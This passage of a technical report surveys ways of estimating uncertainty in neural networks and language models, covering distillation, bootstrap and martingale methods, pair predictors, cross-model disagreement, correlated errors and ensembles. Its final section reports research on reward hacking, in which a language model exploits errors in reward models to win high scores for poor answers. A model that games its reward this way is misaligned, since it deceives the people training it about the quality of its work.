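The argument holds only if each input is scored on one outcome. Two tosses of the same coin would tell the two forecasters apart, because the second forecaster expects the tosses to match. Joint predictions can distinguish ignorance from noise for the same reason, but most training sets give each photograph or sentence only one label.

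The theorem does not apply to a student that copies an existing ensemble, because its training targets are the members' predictions rather than outcomes. The targets are 95% and 5% when two members predict those values, and 50% twice when both predict 50%. Minimising −ln Dir(pₘ; α) trains the student to represent that difference as well as a Dirichlet can. But the student learns only to describe the ensemble, so if all the members share the same bias, as the graph networks did, a perfect student reproduces their misplaced agreement.

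### A model that teaches itself a distribution

*Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) comes closest to a counterexample. It trains a single network to output a Dirichlet distribution, with the network as its own teacher and no separate ensemble.

For each training image, the network computes a list of internal features once. It then makes several noisy copies by multiplying the features by random Gaussian noise with a mean of 1, and passes each copy through its last layer to get a different prediction. One part of the loss trains these predictions on the true label. Another flattens them with a temperature, fits a Dirichlet distribution to them, and trains the network's noise-free output to match that distribution. After training, the network runs without noise and produces a prediction and a spread in one pass.

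The spread comes from the injected noise. For a linear last layer with features hᵢ and weights wᵢ, independent noise with standard deviation σ gives a score a variance of

σ² · Σᵢ wᵢ² hᵢ².

Like the variance from dropout, this variance depends on a noise level that the engineer chose and on the size of the weights and features, not directly on which answers the training data leave undetermined. In the two-weight model, suppose training has set the first weight to 2 and the second is still at its random initial value of 0.1. The variance is 36σ² at (3, 0), where the data determine the answer, and 0.16σ² at (0, 4), where they don't. Training a deep network under noise also shapes its features, so the mismatch may be less severe there, but the method doesn't ensure that the spread is larger where the data leave the answer undetermined.

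Even so, the network improved on an ordinary one. Fathullah and Gales trained both on CIFAR-100 and compared them with an ensemble of five:

| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.6% | 1.11 | 12.0% |
| Self-distribution distillation | 75.7% | 0.87 | 2.5% |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 79.3% | 0.76 | 1.4% |

It was also better at detecting unfamiliar images. The AUROC figures below, in percent, separate the three estimates that a Dirichlet output provides.

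| Estimate | LSUN, self-distilled | LSUN, ensemble | House numbers, self-distilled | House numbers, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 80.7 | 82.9 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Aleatoric part | 80.8 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 86.8 |
| Epistemic part | 80.0 | 79.2 | 81.2 | 85.0 |

An ordinary network's entropy scored 79.8 on LSUN and 81.8 on house numbers. The self-distilled network's gains therefore came mostly from its average prediction and its aleatoric estimate. Its epistemic estimate, which is meant to replace the ensemble's disagreement, scored lowest of its three measures on both tests and no better than the ordinary network's entropy on house numbers. On LSUN it scored slightly higher than the ensemble's disagreement, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between training runs.

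The epistemic estimate improved when Fathullah and Gales distilled a real ensemble of five separately trained, self-distilled networks into one Dirichlet student. The student's estimate scored 86.4 on LSUN and 87.6 on house numbers, higher than the ensemble of ordinary networks on both. This fits the view that separate training runs supply information that noise in one network doesn't. However, a more elaborate student, which kept the differences between the five networks separate from the noise within each, scored only 80.7 and 74.5, so the quality of the estimate depends on more than the source of the spread.

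Self-distribution distillation is consistent with the theorem about losses. The network learns its average prediction from the labels, and the noise and the temperature determine how much spread the other part of the loss trains it to produce. The method shows that a network can learn to reproduce a spread it generated itself, and that doing so makes it less overconfident.

*Semantic Self-Distillation* (2026) stores the spread of a language model's own sampled answers in a student, which avoids sampling many answers to each new question. These samples are outcomes, whereas distribution distillation uses the ensemble members' probabilities as targets. Since one model's samples don't separate ignorance from noise, a student that stores their spread can't separate the two either.

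## Recovering uncertainty from a model's own samples

Statisticians routinely estimate uncertainty from a fitted model's own predictions, which seems to contradict this report's claim. In the parametric bootstrap, for example, they fit new models to data that the original model generated. The disagreement between the new models is a sound measure of uncertainty as long as the original model is roughly right.

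### The parametric bootstrap

Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, so the fitted probability of heads is 0.7. The bootstrap then has three steps:

1. Simulate 10 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7.
2. Estimate the probability again from the simulated tosses alone.
3. Repeat this many times and compute the standard deviation of the new estimates.

One simulated dataset might contain 8 heads and the next only 5, which gives estimates of 0.8 and 0.5. The standard deviation of the estimates over many repetitions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.145. If the original data were 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, each simulated dataset would also have 1,000 tosses, and the standard deviation would be 0.0145. These standard deviations estimate how much the fitted probability would vary if someone collected the data again.

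The refitted models disagree less when they have more data, as the members of an ensemble should. A forecast of 70% has a total variance of 0.21. Variance between the refitted models accounts for 0.021 of this after 10 tosses and only 0.00021 after 1,000.

The method depends on the number of tosses, which the model doesn't contain. The fitted model is the single number 0.7 in both cases. Someone who had only the model and guessed a sample size of 10 would get 0.145, even if the model came from 1,000 tosses.

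Self-distillation usually does not account for this number. Students trained on the soft target "70% heads" all learn exactly 0.7, so their spread is zero. Fitting each student perfectly to one sampled answer is in effect a bootstrap with a sample size of one, which is why such students could disagree by a full bit about the familiar coin.

Even with the right sample size, the bootstrap can underestimate uncertainty. Suppose the two-weight linear model is trained on n noisy labels, all for the input (1, 0), with noise variance σ². Across refits to simulated labels, the first weight has variance σ²/n. If all refits start from the same initial weights, the second weight never changes, so the prediction variance is 9σ²/n at both (3, 0) and (3, 4). The simulated labels reproduce the noise in the data but not the lack of data about the second weight. Drawing new initial weights for each refit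 would add the missing 16α² at (3, 4), where α² is the variance of each initial weight.

### Martingale posteriors

A second method lets the predictor learn from its samples as it goes. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the idea that uncertainty comes from missing observations. If we had seen every toss a coin could ever produce, we would know its probability of heads. They therefore simulate the missing observations:

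1. Start with the prediction based on the real data.
2. Draw the next outcome from this prediction.
3. Update the prediction as if the outcome were real.
4. Continue until the prediction settles, and record the result.
5. Return to the real data and repeat many times.

The spread of the recorded results measures the uncertainty.

For the coin, a simple rule is to use the share of heads so far as the predicted probability of heads, counting real and simulated tosses alike. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a simulated head raises the prediction to 8/11, or 0.727, and a simulated tail lowers it to 7/11, or 0.636. Later tosses change the prediction less and less, so each run settles on a value, which varies from run to run. These values follow a Beta(7, 3) distribution, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.138.

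After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the first simulated toss changes the prediction by less than 0.001. The runs stay close together, and their final values follow Beta(700, 300), with a standard deviation of 0.0145.

| Standard deviation of the results | 7 heads in 10 tosses | 700 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric bootstrap | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Martingale posterior | 0.138 | 0.0145 |
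| Frozen model, unlimited samples | 0 | 0 |
| Students trained on soft targets | 0 | 0 |

With a frozen model, the share of heads approaches 0.7 in every run. The updating predictor gives a different result because the size of its updates depends on how many tosses it has already counted. Seeing the spread also requires many runs, since each run gives only one value.

When the predictor follows Bayes' rule, the final values are exact draws from the posterior, by a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten measurements whose noise has a variance of 1. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.30, and after 1,000 simulated measurements per run, the distribution of the final values was very close to that posterior.

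Their own contribution is to extend the method to predictors that have no explicit prior. To guarantee that the runs settle, they use the martingale condition, which requires the average of the possible updated predictions, weighted by their probabilities, to equal the current prediction. The coin rule satisfies it because 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7. Under this condition, simulated outcomes spread the predictions out without changing their average.

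### Networks that read a dataset as input

Some neural networks also update their predictions without changing their weights. A prior-data fitted network takes a table of examples as input and predicts the outcome for a new row. Engineers train it on a huge number of synthetic tables so it learns to approximate what Bayes' rule would predict. The best-known example is TabPFN. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN's uncertainty depends closely on the prior its designers built into the synthetic tables.

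TabPFN's output combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, just as the forecast of 70% heads does. One way to separate them is to draw an outcome from the network's prediction, add it to the table, run the network again and repeat. *TabMGP* (2025) builds a martingale posterior using only TabPFN's own predictions and reports reliable uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data.

Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, see two problems with repeatedly running the network. They cite evidence that modern transformers, the type of network behind TabPFN and most language models, substantially violate the martingale condition. The computation also grows with at least the cube of the number of simulated rows. They therefore use only the network's first prediction and update it with a formula:

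new prediction = (1 − a) × old prediction + a × a distribution concentrated near the simulated outcome.

For the coin, the step size *a* is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of tosses so far. Nagler and Rügamer use steps that shrink more slowly, at a rate that depends on the number of columns in the table, because flexible models learn more slowly when there are more columns. With ten columns, 100 times as many rows reduce the spread by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 10 for the coin. The network supplies the starting prediction, but the step-size formula determines how quickly uncertainty falls as data accumulate.

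The method was tested on eight real datasets by computing 90% intervals for the 90th percentile of the outcome. With TabPFN, the intervals contained the reference value in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset. Intervals from a bootstrap that resampled the real rows contained it in 57% to 90% of cases and took longer to compute. With TabICL, a similar network, the ranges were 72% to 91% for the method and 40% to 81% for the bootstrap.

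Nobody knows the true percentiles for these datasets, so the reference values came from a separate prior-data fitted network that received the larger, held-out part of the data. If both networks had made the same error, it would have counted as correct.

### Errors in the starting model

A martingale posterior can also be too narrow. In *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026), a predictor simulated observations with half the variance of the real ones. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true mean in only 77% to 86% of repeated experiments.

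One remedy is to start groups of runs from different random resamples of the real data. This raised coverage to between 97% and 99.5%. The differences between resamples reflect the real variance, so they add the variation that the predictor underestimates. But if the predictor already estimated the variance correctly, the method counts the uncertainty twice and makes the intervals about 41% wider than necessary.

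The drawback was greater in a regression with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, where the noise varied in a way the predictor did not account for. For the nonzero coefficients, coverage rose from 79% to 92%, but the intervals became almost four times as long. The remedy also requires the original data, so someone who has only the trained model can't use it.

Resampling corrects the width of the intervals, but it does not correct the error if the predictor converges to the wrong value. Wang and colleagues treat this error as an irreducible bias. The same problem affects the parametric bootstrap. If we repeatedly draw 1,000 answers from the model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 99% and refit to each sample, the new estimates of that probability have a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. Every refitted model will strongly favour "Sydney" because its data came from a model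 that nearly always answers "Sydney".

With a martingale posterior, this follows from the method's requirement that simulated outcomes don't move the prediction on average. The results of the runs are therefore centred on the starting prediction, whether or not it is right. Nagler and Rügamer prove that when two starting predictions differ, the difference carries over to the results almost in full if there are enough data. When they narrowed TabPFN's starting predictions by a fifth, coverage fell.

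Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads on its first three tosses. The fitted probability of heads is then 1, so every simulated toss is heads, and both the bootstrap and the updating rule give a spread of zero. A forecaster who began by treating every bias as equally likely would estimate 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The difference comes entirely from the prior, which simulation from the fitted model cannot supply.

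### Learning to predict pairs of answers

For the updating coin predictor, we don't need thousands of simulated tosses to find the variance. The first update already determines it:

0.7 × (8/11 − 0.7) = 0.0191,

which is the square of 0.138. In general, the variance is the probability of an outcome times the amount by which seeing that outcome once raises its probability. This holds for any predictor that treats repeated outcomes as draws from one unknown, fixed distribution.

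*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to make this update correctly. Each training example has two independent answers to the same question, such as labels from two people for one photograph. The network learns to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer. The paper calls reading the first answer "cheating", because an expert would gain nothing from seeing someone else's answer.

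After training, nobody needs to supply a second answer. We take any answer y, compute its probability p(y), then compute the probability p(y | y) that the network gives to y after reading y as the first answer. The variance estimate is

p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)].

For the earlier drawing of a rabbit or duck, the variance is 0 if the drawing is ambiguous, because reading "rabbit" leaves the probability of "rabbit" at 50%. If the network instead lacks knowledge, reading "rabbit" raises that probability to 100%, and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

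Johnson and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each pair occurs. The variance then equals the average squared gap between p(y) and the true probability. If a calibrated network gives many coins a 50% chance of heads, with a variance of at most 0.0005, then at least 95% of those coins have a true probability of heads between 40% and 60%.

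The method can detect errors that all members of an ensemble share. In one test, the true probability changed too quickly with the input for the networks to follow. With plenty of data, an ensemble's members converged on the same wrong curve, so they disagreed little. The pair predictor fitted the true probability no better there, but its variance estimate was high because the second answer in each training pair showed that the first contained information the network lacked.

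A larger test used photographs that more than 50 people had labelled, so the researchers could compare predictions with how those people's labels were actually split. In a harder version, they scrambled the centre of each photograph and added classes. The table gives each method's predicted variance and the actual squared error, both summed over classes and averaged over photographs.

| Method | Predicted variance | Actual error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
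|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair predictor, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair predictor, Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled in the harder version, but the disagreement among its members did not change. The ensemble was also trained on both labels for each photograph, but as separate examples, so the advantage came from learning the labels as pairs, not from having more labels.

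The method also works for generated text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often than later ones. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model gave "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of 0.2%. When given that statement as a first answer, it raised the probability of repeating it to 2.4%. Both figures are low because there are many ways to describe a digit, but the first divided by the second is 0.09, close to the one in ten chance that an unknown digit is a seven. For "That's an even number", the ratio was 0.53.

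If the model is calibrated, one minus this ratio is an upper bound on the average rate of false statements. The bound usually held in the test. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it exceeded 10,000 for a few malformed sentences. The guarantee is also limited to questions from the same distribution as the training questions.

The main obstacle is collecting two independent answers to each question. Sampling both from an existing model, the teacher, would not help. Once a student model had learned the teacher's probabilities, seeing the first sample would not improve its prediction of the second, so its variance estimate would be zero even where the teacher was wrong. If the student had not fully learned those probabilities, the estimate would measure how far its predictions were from the teacher's, not how far the teacher's were from the truth.

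### Epinets

The epinet that Osband and colleagues proposed needs only one label per input. It gives a network an extra input, a list z of random numbers, and adds two small networks to the main one:

score(x, z) = main network(x) + trainable part(x, z) + fixed random part(x, z).

Each value of z acts as one ensemble member, so the epinet makes joint predictions by averaging over values of z, as an ensemble averages over its members. The fixed part works like a randomised prior function. Training cancels its variation on familiar inputs but may not cancel it on unfamiliar ones.

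The fixed part, not the labels, determines how large the variation should be on unfamiliar inputs. Its design and scale encode the engineer's prior beliefs. Osband and colleagues consider this part essential for good performance when data are limited. They prove that a linear epinet approaches the exact posterior as the list z gets longer, if the fixed part matches the true prior and training adds suitable noise to the targets.

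"Epistemic Neural Networks" added an epinet to a trained ImageNet classifier without changing the classifier's weights. The combined model made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, although it had fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its accuracy on single labels hardly changed. An engineer can thus add useful disagreement to an existing model with little extra computation, but the epinet learns from real labels, not from the model's own predictions.

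The epinet did less well in Johnson and colleagues' test with photographs. It predicted a variance of 0.015 when the actual error was 0.071, and 0.087 in the harder version when the error was 0.163. Its estimate rose when the task became harder, unlike the ensemble's disagreement. Each group tested its own method with the measure that method was designed for, so the results don't show which method is better in general.

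### Iterative prompting

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues proposed iterative prompting to estimate epistemic uncertainty in language models without special training. They put the model's earlier answer into the prompt, ask the question again, and measure how much the probabilities change. This resembles the first step of a martingale posterior, with the prompt as the record of simulated outcomes.

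The change measures ignorance only if the model gives the earlier answer the weight an independent expert's answer would deserve. The pair predictor learns to do this from independent answers, but an ordinary language model learns from text in which people often repeat, correct or argue with what someone wrote before. It may repeat an answer because the answer is in the prompt, or avoid it because the question seems to ask for something new. If adding "Canberra" to the prompt raises the probability of that answer from 1% to 90%, the probabilities alone don't show whether the model was unsure of Australia's capital or is just copying.

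Confident errors are also hard to detect this way. When a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 99%, reading "Sydney" can raise that probability by at most one percentage point. The variance formula gives at most 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, whether or not "Sydney" is correct.

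## Uncertainty estimates in deployed systems

A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 99% will repeat its mistake almost every time we ask it for Australia's capital. If a model from another company answers "Canberra", we know that at least one of them is wrong. Most engineers cannot afford to train several large language models, but they can compare existing ones. This comparison is less useful the more often the models make the same mistakes.

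### Comparing one language model with others

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* measures what a comparison adds. A small network scores the similarity of two answers, with 1 for the same meaning. The method then computes three quantities:

- own variation = 1 − average similarity between the model's own answers,
- total = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of every model in the group,
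- cross-model term = total − own variation.

The researchers treat a model's own variation as aleatoric uncertainty and the cross-model term as epistemic. Suppose a model always answers "Sydney", so its own variation is 0. In its group of five, one other model also always answers "Sydney" and the remaining three always answer "Canberra". If different cities have a similarity of 0, the total is 0.6, all of it from the cross-model term. That term would be 0 if the other four models were exact copies of the first, or if they were unrelated models that all answered "Sydney".

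The main experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, all released in 2024. The models answered 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. The researchers estimated a model's own variation from ten of its answers and the total from two answers by each of the five models, so both estimates used ten answers. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones, averaged over the five models.

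| Task | Own variation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions within a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the cross-model term raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58, still not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

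Drawing more answers from one model did not close the gap. In a separate test on TriviaQA, going from 5 to 20 answers raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.78 to 0.81, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. This is expected if extra answers from one model only improve the estimate of that model's entropy.

Comparing models was most useful when a model kept giving the same answer. Among the 5% of cases where the model's own answers varied least, the cross-model term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier methods would miss these errors because they consult a second model only when the first one's answers vary.

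However, the cross-model term lowered AUROC in 8 of the 50 model-task combinations, five of which involved Llama. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on school mathematics, yet its AUROC there fell from 0.73 to 0.63. The researchers suggest that such losses may occur when weaker models wrongly disagree with the strongest one, making its correct answer look doubtful.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret when a question has many good answers. For example, two accurate summaries of an article can differ in what they include. Across tasks, the cross-model term worked better when the models' successes overlapped more (a correlation of 0.72). It works best when the models give the same right answer but make different mistakes.

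On one processor, collecting ten answers took 244 seconds with one model and 392 seconds with five models, which were loaded in turn and sampled twice each. With five processors, the five-model run took about 78 seconds.

### Newer models that repeat themselves

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a more recent test of consistency. In a graduate course, 53 participants collected 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. The questions included GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. In 77% of the results, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

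GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, was about as accurate on the same questions (52% against 48%) but less consistent. Its consistency also predicted correctness better (a rank correlation of 0.35 against 0.20). An engineer who picked the more consistent model would have gained no accuracy and got a less informative signal.

The participants wrote their own prompts, so they asked the same questions in different ways. Even so, on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it. People who compared their answers might think they had confirmed them, although all the answers came from one model.

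The course design has weaknesses. The participants may have shared code, each question had an average of only about 2.5 participants per model, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than the mini model at the same accuracy, but that sample was too small to confirm the difference in rank correlation.

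An exploratory comparison with three of Anthropic's Claude models suggested that the problem extends beyond one company. At the two smaller sizes, GPT and Claude models gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

### Errors that separate models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It counts how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

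These chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. A badly worded question could lead unrelated models to the same wrong option, so not all the excess comes from shared training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and estimated how likely each wrong option was to be chosen, based on the other models' answers. After this correction, agreement on wrong answers still exceeded chance, by 17% of the largest possible excess for the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 9% for the pairs that wrote least alike.

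Shared origins explain some of the agreement on errors between models in Kim and colleagues' data. On HuggingFace, sharing a base architecture was associated with a rise of 7.6 percentage points in this agreement, and sharing a developer with a rise of 6.6 points. On Helm, two Llama models built from the same language model chose the same wrong option 97% of the time.

A company name is an unreliable guide to a model's ancestry, though. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

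More accurate models also make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. According to the regression for Helm, when two models from different companies with average accuracy are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Comparing models may therefore reveal a smaller share of their remaining errors as they improve, even though they make fewer errors overall.

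These shared errors matter when one language model grades another. A judge that uses its own answers as the reference marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. In Kim and colleagues' tests, judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company or model family. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

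Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of this agreement may be justified, since the employers had the same job description and some applicants fit it better. But 20 rejections are much weaker evidence about an applicant than 20 independent rejections would be.

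Newer models show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for Gemini, the best model. Voting therefore did better than picking a model at random, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. It did worse than Gemini partly because it gave the weakest models an equal vote.

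A better sign of shared errors is how far the vote's accuracy fell below what independent models would achieve. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. At least one of the real models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often produced a wrong answer.

Some of these shared errors came from the questions. A few questions asked about a document the models had not received, and one option contradicted itself by giving a percentage as both "thirty" and "10". The models also tended to miss answers such as "none of the above". Their agreement on wrong options therefore doesn't always mean they learned the same falsehood, but someone who treats agreement as confirmation will accept the wrong answer in either case.

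### The effective size of an ensemble

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how many independent members a correlated ensemble is worth. Suppose each of N members makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

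The average of n independent members would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective size,

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

As the number of members N grows, the effective size of the ensemble approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between members. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand members are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Exact copies that always give the same answer have a correlation of 1, so their effective size is 1 however many there are.

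*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured these correlations on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The paper measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 100,000 for a true value of 1,000 has an error of 2.

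| Source of the answers | Correlation of errors | Effective size of 5 answers | Effective size of 30 answers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.906 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Different models | 0.591 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.69 |

For thirty answers from one model, for example, the formula gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10.

The correlation describes errors across all the questions. On any one question, a model's answers vary independently around its own average answer, not around the truth. Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into the model's average error on the question and the remaining variation. Averaging more answers reduces only the remaining variation, which made up about 9% of the variance in errors. An engineer who looks only at how much the answers vary misses the rest of that variance.

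As a result, averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error of one answer by a median of only 1.7%. If each model's answers had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

The experiments also changed how much the answers varied, with almost no effect on their accuracy. In one test, five instances of the same model read each other's answers and revised their own. On a typical question, the range containing the middle half of the five answers shrank by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five instances gave exactly the same number on at least half of the questions. The variance of the models' average errors across questions fell by only 0.9%.

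A second set of runs compared this discussion with private revision, in which each instance saw only its own earlier answer. Discussion reduced the typical range from 0.22 to 0.05 powers of ten, while private revision increased it to 0.43. The error fell by about the same small amount with both methods (0.021 and 0.029). Raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 widened the range from 0.10 to 0.44 but changed the error by at most about 1%. A narrow range therefore reflected how the team had worked and was little guide to its accuracy.

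Using different models helped more. A team of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than single-model teams made from those five, but it was no better than a team made only from the best of them. None of the 4,928 mixtures tested did significantly better than the best single-model team overall.

These results come from open models, most of them small, with extended reasoning turned off, so they may not hold for the strongest current systems. Faulty reference answers also create shared errors, because they make every model look wrong in the same direction. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible cases, but removing them changed the average shared error by only about 5%.

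Voting has a similar limit. A companion study, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), shows that a vote among many samples from one model converges to the model's most common answer. On school mathematics problems, a single answer was right 34% of the time on average, and at least one of 30 answers was right on 54% of problems. Voting closed almost none of this gap. The models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low, but the limit on voting applies at any level of accuracy.

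### Shared targets in reinforcement learning

Some systems act on disagreement without a person checking it. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. It trains a network, called a Q-function, to predict the total future reward of an action. The record contains only immediate rewards, so the training target adds the network's own prediction for what follows:

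target = reward + γ × predicted value of the next action,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A Q-function is therefore a model trained partly on its own predictions. If it overestimates an action that the record doesn't contain, the mistake can spread to other predictions, and no new experience will correct it.

Engineers often guard against this with an ensemble of Q-functions. They can score each action by the members' average prediction minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score of actions that the members disagree about. Many methods also train every member on the same target, computed from this pessimistic estimate. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that sharing the target can make the estimate optimistic instead of pessimistic.

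We can see how this happens in a linear model like the earlier ones, but with three weights. Each member's initial weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The record contains one action, with input (1, 0, 0) and no reward, and the next action has input (0, 0, 4). The discount γ is 0.5. Training changes only the first weight, w₁, and we want the value of an action with input (−1, 1, 0), which is w₂ − w₁.

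With separate targets, each member uses its own prediction, 4w₃, for the next action. Its target is half of that, so w₁ becomes 2w₃. The value of the new action is then w₂ − 2w₃, which has mean 0 and variance 1 + 4 = 5 across members.

With a shared target, the ensemble first computes a pessimistic value for the next action. The members' predictions have mean 0 and standard deviation 4, so this value is −4, and every member's target is −2. Each member ends up with w₁ = −2 and assigns the new action a value of w₂ + 2.

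| Value of the new action | Separate targets | Shared target |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 1 |
| Pessimistic estimate | −2.24 | +1 |

Without pessimism, the average prediction would be 0. The shared target raises the supposedly pessimistic estimate above 0, because a low value for the first weight increases the predicted value of an action whose first input is negative. It also removes most of the disagreement, because the members' predictions no longer reflect their separate uncertainty about the next action. A system that chose actions by this estimate would favour an action it had no data on.

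Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, separate targets never produce an optimistic estimate in this sense, but shared targets can. To check whether this was rare, they simulated linear models on 1,000 random datasets, and shared targets gave an optimistic estimate on 221 of them.

One method gives each Q-function its own network and its own targets. It did much better than earlier methods on difficult benchmark tasks, such as steering a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. Ensembles that saved computation by sharing parts of their networks were competitive on easier tasks but failed on harder ones.

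Ensemble members trained partly on their own predictions can thus still disagree in useful ways, as long as each uses only its own. They disagree less when they all learn from one combined prediction, because they are then trained on the same targets, like students of a single teacher, which agree on its transfer set.

### Ensembles of reward models

Training a language model on human preferences usually involves a reward model, a network that scores answers as a human rater might. The language model learns to write answers with high scores. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model finds answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

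An ensemble of reward models can catch some scoring errors. Suppose three reward models score a poor answer as 9, 2 and 2. Using the lowest score prevents the language model from benefiting from the mistaken 9. But if all three give another poor answer an 8, they don't disagree and the lowest score is still 8. Training the language model to get high scores will push it towards answers that the whole ensemble overrates.

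How much training the members share affects how often this happens. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one kind, the members shared the same pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning on preferences. In the other, the members also had different pretraining seeds. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining worked better than shared pretraining.

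Neither kind of reward model ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found cases in which all the reward models had similar error patterns, even when they had been pretrained separately. New seeds change where training starts, but they don't correct a bias that comes from the preference data.

Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ways to make members differ using less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one approach that puts several small output layers on one shared network. Another gives each member its own low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of trainable weights inside the shared network. In a comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, the ensembles with adapters were better at preventing reward hacking.

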